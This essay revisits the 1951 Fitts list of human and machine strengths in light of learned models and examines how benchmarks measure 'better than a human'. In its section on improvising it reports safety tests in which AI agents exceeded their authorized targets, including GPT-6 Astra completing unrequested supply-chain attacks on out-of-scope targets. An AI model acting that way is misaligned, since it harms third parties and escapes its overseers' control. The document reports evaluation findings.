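# Human-versus-machine capability lists in the era of machine learning

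## What a human-versus-machine list is and how it divides work

A human-versus-machine capability list compares people and machines ability by ability, so that designers can decide which parts of a job people should do, which parts machines should do and which parts they should share. Specialists call this decision function allocation. The best-known list dates from 1951 and has eleven statements, six about what humans do better and five about what machines do better. It is usually called the Fitts list, after Paul Fitts, the Ohio State University psychologist who edited the report in which it appeared, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Designers and researchers have used, amended and criticized it since.

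In 1951 a machine did what its designer had built it to do. Many machines today learn their abilities from data, and they do well at some of the things the list reserves for people. This casts doubt on individual entries. It also raises the larger question of whether comparing abilities is a sound way to divide work at all when machines keep changing.

### The list of 1951

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the Air Navigation Development Board. The board, a US government body, was planning new air traffic control equipment and wanted advice on which research into human operators to fund. The ten authors, psychologists from private and government laboratories, produced their first draft over ten days in August 1950.

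The researchers did not know what the future system would look like. It might be fully automatic, or automatic with people monitoring it. People might perform only certain critical functions, or they might stay in charge, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them. To forecast what role people should have, the researchers looked for general statements about what people and machines each do better. They settled on eleven, closely paraphrased below.

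| Humans appear to do better at | Present-day machines appear to do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
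| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods, and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Induction here means forming a general principle from many observations, and deduction means working out what follows from given rules. The authors gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example of induction, and thought that many of the later refinements came by deduction.

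The entries are not equally well supported. The machine's lead in speed was based on measurements. Pilots who had sat blindfolded and lost their bearings took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correction once they saw their instruments. The authors called judgment "nebulous" and warned that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They had not quite settled the wording either, since the summary at the front of the same report has memory where the list has judgment and splits speed and power into two items.

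The 1951 Fitts list compared humans only with the machines of the day, and it came with the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The warning was justified, as de Winter and Hancock (2015) found in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* that people believed machines had surpassed humans in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 list had credited to humans.

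### From a list to a division of work

Fitts and colleagues supplied no procedure to go with their list. They observed that designers had few rules to follow in deciding between a person and a machine, and they made finding such rules the first objective of the research they proposed. Someone who uses a list of this kind literally, though, goes through five steps:

1. Split the job into functions. According to HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, engineering psychologists typically work backward from the output that the system should deliver to the conditions that must hold if it is to deliver it.
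2. Compare human and machine on each function, by experiment or from what researchers already know.
3. Apply a rule. The simplest is to give each function to whichever party does it better; the HFES account adds cost, and asks which party does it more reliably and economically.
4. Hand the work over, and settle how information and control pass between the two parties, including when one of them fails.
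5. Revise the division when the abilities of either party change, or when the results disappoint.

In keeping aircraft apart near a busy airport, one function is to check that no two aircraft have the same block of space. This is routine and repetitive and involves many things at once, so the list favors a machine. Another function is to deal with an emergency unlike any earlier one, which calls for improvisation and judgment, so the list favors the controller. So far the method works smoothly, and Fitts and colleagues did want equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same space.

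But they also saw problems that a designer would miss by only comparing people and machines one function at a time. A controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having followed the traffic up to that moment, and people with little to do become bored and inattentive. Giving the routine work to a machine can therefore make the person worse at the work that remains. Their conclusion was that people are poor monitors of machines, that machines should as a rule monitor people, and that human tasks should be active and interesting.

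The comparison also misses other drawbacks. Fitts and colleagues noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. They also described new flight-progress boards, which most control centres placed where the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistants learned little on the job, so the authorities thought they might have to open special schools. A designer who asked only whether a human or a machine was better at displaying or reading flight data would have missed this problem.

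### An objection and a defence

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, used difficulties like these to argue against the whole method. They argued that allocation by list treats automation as substitution, in which the designer moves a function from a person to a machine and assumes that nothing else changes. They denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer could list in two columns. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and a list of who does what cannot show how the work itself changes. They proposed asking instead how people and automation can get along together.

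*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites an earlier study of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only after an elaborate set-up before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, chose the channels to show in a window with a fixed scale, and brought that window up on the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A comparison of how well humans and machines monitor blood pressure would not have identified this set-up work, because it did not exist until the new equipment arrived.

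De Winter and Dodou (2011) are the list's chief defenders. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, they treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain or predict the allocations that engineers make, and they judge it as they would other theories, by plausibility, simplicity and fit with observation. The theory's single regularity is that engineers automate a function where the machine surpasses the human, and that automating it otherwise makes no sense. De Winter and Dodou find that this matches practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where computers mostly gather data and run the routine controls while people diagnose, plan and decide. They grant that not all eleven statements still hold, and that Fitts himself in 1962 called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". They complain that critics offer theories of partnership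 and cooperation that are hard to test and give a designer no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A theory can correctly predict which functions engineers will automate, but that gives engineers no reason to keep choosing the same way, and the automation can still have the side effects that Dekker and Woods describe. The good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the machine column partly described existing automation from the start. Fitts and colleagues remarked that machines excel in the kinds of things that society had already turned over to them. Still, the demand for a rule seems fair. A control room designer has to decide whether a person or a program should do a given check, and the advice to make them get along does not settle that.

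Critics have not always read the 1951 text carefully, either. de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, describe it as more often critiqued than read. Hollnagel and Dekker, for example, twice credit Fitts with the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", as evidence that he saw people as unreliable components in need of engineering. The remark comes from a nineteenth-century textbook of mechanics, in a passage that goes on to place the worker in the first rank of all instruments. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, quoted it in the foreword to illustrate an outlook he thought psychologists were abandoning. The misattribution does not affect Dekker and Woods's argument, which concerns the method rather than Fitts's beliefs about workers.

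### Fixed devices and learned models

Fitts and colleagues assumed that a designer determines a machine's behaviour in advance. They wrote that a machine will attempt only the kinds of solution its designer planned for. It could compute faster than any person, but someone had to build in the rules, and nobody had yet made a machine that reasoned inductively.

The modern counterpart of such a device is the conventional program, which follows rules written by people and gives the same output for the same input. Hollnagel and Dekker describe it formally as a finite automaton, which has a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O*, a set of internal states *S*, and two rules. The rule λ: *S* × *I* → *S* determines the next state from the current state and the input, and the rule δ: *S* × *I* → *O* determines the output from the same pair. In a ticket machine, for example, the state is the sum paid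 so far and the input is a coin. The rule λ adds the coin's value to the sum, and δ issues a ticket when the sum reaches the fare. A foreign coin is not one of the predefined inputs, so the machine can do nothing useful with it. Anyone who knows the two rules can work out, at least in principle, what the machine will do in every case.

A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers choose a general structure with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure then alters the numbers, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. Image classifiers learn to label photographs this way, and large language models learn to continue a text. The finished model still runs on a computer and is still formally an automaton, but no person wrote its rules, and for the most part nobody can work them out from the numbers. Language models also commonly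 pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Training is itself a kind of induction, from examples to a general pattern, and the 1951 list assigns induction to humans.

The older picture of the machine has nevertheless persisted. Collins (2017), in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, quotes the design writer Don Norman, who describes machines as "rigid, precise, and relatively fixed". By early 2024, Tesla was shipping versions of its automated driving system built on an end-to-end neural network, a single learned model that turns sensor data into driving commands. De Winter and Eisma point out that this places new demands on the driver, and that as of mid-2025 researchers in their own field had published almost nothing about it.

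Each entry in a human-versus-machine list makes a single judgment about whether people or machines do a whole function better. That is safe for an adding machine, which adds all numbers equally well, but a learned model may succeed on most cases and fail on one that looks the same to its user. Assigning the function to whichever party does better on average then gives some cases to the wrong party, so the work may have to be divided case by case. Even when one party does a task better, its time may be worth more elsewhere. The list also needs revising more often, because a developer can replace the model with a newly trained version while the job and the equipment around it stay the same, and the new version may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly.

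Machine learning most changes how designers compare people with machines. A designer could reason from a fixed device's specification about what it would do, but somebody has to test a learned model, and test people on the same work. Fitts and colleagues had already asked for what such a test requires on the human side: norms of performance for each task, the spread between individuals, and measures that allow a meaningful comparison of a person with a particular machine.

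## How "better than a human" is measured

In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that their system of language models reached the right diagnosis in 80 to 85.5% of 304 hospital cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the conditions were unusual. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that favors extreme diagnostic puzzles. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or ask a colleague. The 20% average does not measure how a hospital's own doctors do on ordinary cases with their usual references, which the hospital would want to know when deciding who should diagnose its patients.

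"Machines are better at X" has a definite meaning only when we specify which people the machine is compared with (average workers, qualified experts or the best expert available), what tools and how much time they get, who scores the results, how often attempts must succeed, and what each attempt costs. The human baseline is the measured performance of those people under those conditions. The machine being tested must be specified just as carefully. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) treat a measured limitation as evidence about one model on one date, and add that better software around the same model can remove it.

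Published comparisons are often less strict than this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, chart models against people on several well-known tests, using the human scores published with each test. For two of the tests, GAIA and WebArena, the human and machine scores come from different samples, so part of any gap may come from differences between the samples.

### Time allowed: RE-Bench

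METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench from seven machine-learning engineering tasks. In its best-known result, whether human experts or AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) scored higher depended on the time allowed. According to Stanford's AI Index of 2025, as Margondai and colleagues report it, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

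METR has since run the tasks on later models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the pass rates from METR's logs as 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These runs record only a pass or a fail. They do not repeat the comparison at two and 32 hours, so they don't show whether experts would still win when given 32 hours.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each person or model could use one graphics processor for 40 hours of computing within a 120-hour period. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder wrote and ran the programs for everyone. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier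 was 40/20 = 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, against $9,123 for an expert. A model has now beaten experts on a longer time budget than the one on which agents used to lose, though the tasks were different and the programming had been removed. The problems came with a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never worked without the score, but the drop suggests that some of the machine's lead depends on having a clear target.

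An agent's score is hard to interpret without its time limit. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.1% with 1/128 of the normal time and 44.2% with the full time. Time limits can also distort measurements of human performance. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, 2026) compared human-only reproductions of research results with ones that used AI, and found that AI made the work about twice as fast. A fifth of the human-only attempts hit the time limit before finishing, so the true speedup was probably larger.

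### Average accuracy and long jobs

If a machine gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *p*ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100 steps. To complete all 100 steps with 99% probability, the machine would need about 99.99% accuracy per step, or one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

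Steps in real tasks are seldom independent, and people and machines can both correct mistakes, which can reverse a comparison. A person might make errors on 2% of steps but notice and fix nine out of ten of them. Errors then survive in 0.2% of steps, so the chance of a correct result after 100 steps is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. A machine that gets 99% of steps right but never corrects itself would beat this person on a test of single steps, 99% to 98%, but would complete the whole job correctly only 37% of the time.

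A designer therefore has to test whole jobs, including the chance to notice and fix errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that leading systems still struggled with in February 2026. The required success rate also matters. METR usually quotes its time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, at 50% success, which is far too low for work that nobody will check.

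### Blind grading of professional work: GDPval

Much professional work has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge it. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used professionals as the judges. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer and that account for a large share of wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task for accountants is a profit-and-loss report for a music tour.

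For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, and ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the expert's work.

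The result is not precise to the decimal place. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and some could probably tell which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The result also averages over tasks of different lengths, and models did best on those that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The instructions were also unusually complete, whereas people at work often have to find out for themselves what a task requires. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was required.

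Current models very probably score higher than 47.6%, since OpenAI's own models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate, but it is hard to say how much higher without expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. That is close to the rate at which experts agree with each other, though the sample is small. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of turns measures how efficiently a model works, not whether an expert would prefer the result.

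Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for review, *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the expert's, and *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *w* was 39% and *H* was 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as before. Without review and redoing, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast and 474 times as cheap as the expert. With them, the cost advantage shrinks to 1.18 times.

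With these figures, the model starts to save time once *w* passes about 28%. A model that loses most of its comparisons with experts can therefore still be worth using, but GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. The calculation favors the expert by assuming that human work needs no review, and favors the model by leaving out the damage a disastrous mistake can do. When other experts examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic.

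### What the experts scored on GPQA

GPQA is a 2023 multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields, with access to the web, scored 34%, and the best model at the time scored 39%.

The 65% figure depends on the quality of the questions as well as the experts' ability. When an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert might have made a mistake, or the question might have been ambiguous or wrong. Discounting the cases in which experts recognized their own mistakes raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% could still include either kind of error.

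Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both checking experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. This filter removed many bad questions, but it also selected questions that experts get right, so the 65% expert baseline doesn't apply to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page still gives 65% for Diamond, while the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7%.

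The difference between the two expert baselines matters for models that score close to them. In the UK institute's December 2025 runs, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, level with experts on one baseline and below them on the other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%, well above both. The best models have passed the experts on questions of this kind by either baseline.

### Contaminated, faulty and self-graded tests

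A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the test, a problem called contamination. One documented case is SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models had to name the file containing a bug from the bug's description alone. The models succeeded far more often on projects in SWE-bench than on other projects, which suggests they were relying on memory. Margondai and colleagues also cite the study for estimates that leaked solutions and weak checks had inflated success rates severalfold.

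Test items can also be wrong. In 2025 Gema and colleagues found errors in the answer key for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam that developers had used for years to compare models. If that error rate holds across the test, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. A higher score could mean the model had learned to predict the mistakes.

It also matters who runs the test. Terminal-Bench Science has 70 tasks from real research workflows, and in 2026 its leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 53%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 10%. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the benchmark's own team measured the two lower scores, while the models' developers reported the two higher ones. Comparing 22% with 65% therefore means comparing an outside measurement with a company's claim about its own product, though the newer models may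 well be that much better. Epoch AI, a research organization, checks developers' GPQA scores by running the test itself and calculating whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain.

### Do benchmarks say anything?

Despite these faults, benchmark scores are still evidence about whether humans or machines are better at a task. Most of the faults bias scores in a particular direction, and some have a known size. A test with a faulty answer key still separates weak models from strong ones when their scores are below the level where the errors begin to matter. Contamination inflates scores on old questions, but testers can write new ones, and using an outside grader removes the developer's conflict of interest.

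The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad met both conditions. Its problems were new, so no model could have memorized the answers, and the gold-medal result was officially certified. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier the company's systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, under conditions much less like the contestants'. Experts had first translated the problems into formal notation, and the computing took days.

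The medal is strong evidence that machines can solve hard, unfamiliar mathematics problems, including some that require ingenuity. But the human competitors were gifted school students, and they were given complete problems that were known to have solutions. A mathematics department can't use the medal to decide whether a model or a professor should choose what to work on next.

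## The human side of the 1951 list, item by item

De Winter and Hancock asked 249 master's students in engineering and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents from 103 countries whether humans or machines are better at each of the eleven abilities on the Fitts list. Of the abilities the list credits to humans, respondents judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, and humans better at improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment.

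The vote shows what people believed about machines around 2015. These beliefs matter because a designer who thinks machines see better than people will probably let a machine do the watching. But a vote doesn't measure ability. Respondents might have made different comparisons, such as a radar with a lookout or a phone camera with a friend. They also had to choose either humans or machines for each ability, and couldn't answer that it depends on the task. De Winter and Hancock add that in 1951 Fitts and colleagues had already anticipated some of the disagreements. For example, they acknowledged that instruments can respond to light and sound outside the range of human eyes and ears.

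### Detecting faint signals

In 1951 human senses were hard for machines to beat. Fitts and colleagues wrote that the eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night, or a black wire 1/16 inch thick a quarter of a mile away against a clear sky. At that distance the wire spans about 1/4,400 of a degree, roughly 1/2,000 of the full Moon's width. The ear can almost detect the random collisions of air molecules, and at low energies it was far more efficient than any microphone then available.

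Light detectors can now register single photons, the smallest units of light. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls the 1951 list "obviously out of date" because modern sensors and computers outperform people in several of its categories. A learned model can detect a signal in a sensor's output, such as a faint engine noise in wind, after its developers train it on recordings with and without that signal.

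The usual problem with detectors is false alarms. Every detector needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches fainter signals but also more noise. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them, or about 86 a day. If the real event happens once a week, operators get some 600 false alarms for each real one, and they may well stop checking.

Machines detect light and sound better than people do wherever someone has built a sensor for the signal. Sheridan's version of the list also includes chemical energy, which covers smell, and machines' lead in light and sound doesn't show that they lead there too. Detecting a signal is also a separate task from working out what an alarm means.

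### Perceiving patterns

In the 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues gave the example of people recognizing their own cars in different light, from different angles and under varying amounts of dust, although the pattern of energy reaching the eye is never the same twice. They noted that engineers had not built an instrument this versatile.

Learned models learn to recognise a car from labelled photographs, so nobody has to define one. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou already named face recognition and lip-reading as tasks on which computers surpassed people under certain circumstances. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with 5.1% for one trained human annotator. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016)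 described a system that matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations, with both getting about 5.9% of words wrong.

Part of this success depended on the particular test. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, although they would have looked much the same to a person.

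Many current language models accept pictures as well as text and can describe a photograph in detail. They do much worse on some tasks that need no knowledge. *BabyVision* (2026) consists of 388 questions of 22 types, covering things that children aged 3 to 12 can do with little or no help from language, such as spotting a difference, following a line or picturing a shape in space. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. In counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, people got every answer right, while the best model scored 20.5%. In tracing lines through their crossings, Gemini scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero.

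Having to answer in words may be part of the difficulty. A person can trace a line through a tangle with a finger but would struggle to describe the route. *BabyVision* argues that many of the tasks are most naturally solved by drawing, and introduces a second version in which models answer with an image.

Models have similar trouble with clock faces. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best model, GPT-5.4, read analog clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Newer models have come out since both tests and may do considerably better. Still, the results show that a model can be excellent at naming what is in a photograph and poor at reading a dial, so a factory that wants a model to read its old pressure gauges should test it on pressure gauges. Machines lead in sorting familiar sights and sounds in bulk, but as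 of early 2026 people were well ahead on tracing, counting and spatial tasks.

### Improvising

Fitts and colleagues valued human flexibility partly because it could protect against complete breakdown. They mentioned automatic telephone exchanges that had failed completely when overloaded during disasters, where human switchboard operators would probably have got at least some calls through. They added that this might not hold in general.

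An agent built on a language model does not fit the 1951 picture of a machine that attempts only what its designer planned. It can try something else when an action fails, and it can write new software as it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning, made ARC-AGI-3 out of small puzzle games that come without instructions. In one of them, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. No designer had planned this solution. The people who had tried the games could not run code, so this is not a fair comparison between Astra and them.

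OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions another case. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

Agents have done less well on long jobs. Margondai and colleagues cite two tests of models from 2025 or earlier. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with 175 tasks that involve browsing, coding and writing to simulated coworkers. The best agents completed about 30% of them on their own. In Vending-Bench, agents ran a simple simulated business over long periods, and every model had some runs that went off course and never recovered. These complete breakdowns happened during ordinary business and had no clear connection with how much text the model could hold at once. Later agents can keep going on much longer tasks, so such breakdowns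 are very likely rarer now.

An agent that can improvise may also go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. An outside test by the UK AI Security Institute found the opposite order, as reported in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, by tampering with software that the targets relied on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

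AI agents can now improvise too. The remaining reason to put a person in charge of an unusual situation is that an agent improvising a plan can go wrong for a long time, or exceed its authority, before anyone notices.

### Storing knowledge and recalling it in time

This item covers both storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed. Fitts and colleagues granted that people forget much of what they see and hear, but what they remember becomes integrated with everything they already know and remains available years later. The machines of 1951 also had memories, but they were poor at selecting the information an unfamiliar problem required.

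A language model stores knowledge in its adjustable numbers during training. Software can also search a collection of documents and give the model the passages it finds, which is called retrieval. During a job, the model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

Machines are clearly ahead in breadth of stored knowledge. The models that outscore human experts on GPQA's science questions do so in biology, physics and chemistry, whereas each expert was tested in only one field. Models are weaker on rare facts. Margondai and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that a well-calibrated language model must invent some facts of this kind. Roughly, the rate of invention cannot fall much below the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a name with a date. If a fifth of the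 birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that always answers from its training should get about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It can avoid these errors by looking up the date or declining to answer.

A model's ability to recall information at the right moment depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. OpenAI found this when GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company credits with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

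OpenAI's engineers then kept the reasoning, and had the history summarized when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, since it sells the service with these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

A model's memory is weakest for its own past work. A controller who handled or heard about an odd emergency last year can draw on it today. A deployed model's parameters normally don't change after training, so it can use last year's case only if somebody saved a record and the software finds it at the right time. Developers could keep training the model on new cases, but Margondai and colleagues point out that training on successive batches of material can erase what a model learned earlier. Machines are therefore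 better at storage, and with good software they can be better at recall, but people are still better at learning on the job.

### Reasoning inductively

Fitts and colleagues had scientific discovery in mind when they credited people with induction. The ARC-AGI tests examine the same ability on a smaller scale. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored "before" and "after" grids, finds the rule that turns the first into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Because the puzzles use different rules, memorizing old ones is of limited help.

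ARC-AGI-3 tests the same thing through action. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the difference as passive reasoning versus adapting on the fly to new environments.

People used to be far ahead of the leading models. On ARC-AGI-2, according to Margondai and colleagues, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes, while the leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. By July 2026, ARC Prize had reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

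In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had done with Sol. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

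| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

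The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a gap of 54.9 points.

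Losing track of what it had already worked out was probably most of what held Astra back in the standard harness, since the same model solved nearly everything when its history was kept. This casts some doubt on whether the low scores of earlier models show that they could not reason inductively. But lost history doesn't fully explain those scores, since Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, although on a different set of games.

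ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

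The adapter seems to me the fairer harness for comparing models with people in one respect, because the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage without the extra help. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is such a system. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what scientists study.

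Machines now do at least as well as ordinary people at finding the rules of a small closed world, but people still learn from much less data. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A designer need not care how much text a finished model was trained on, but the difference may matter in a new kind of work that has few past examples and no safe way to experiment.

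### Exercising judgment

In the 1951 account, judgment draws on experiences that are similar but not identical to the present situation. Fitts and colleagues described an experienced controller who faces an emergency that differs from every earlier one and recalls similar cases. This description combines predicting what will happen with deciding which outcome is worth having, which economists treat separately. A controller has to estimate how likely two aircraft are to come too close, and somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable to reduce that risk.

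Simple mechanical methods were matching or beating professionals at prediction almost as soon as the list appeared. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formulas typically added up a few facts about a person, each with a fixed weight, to predict outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

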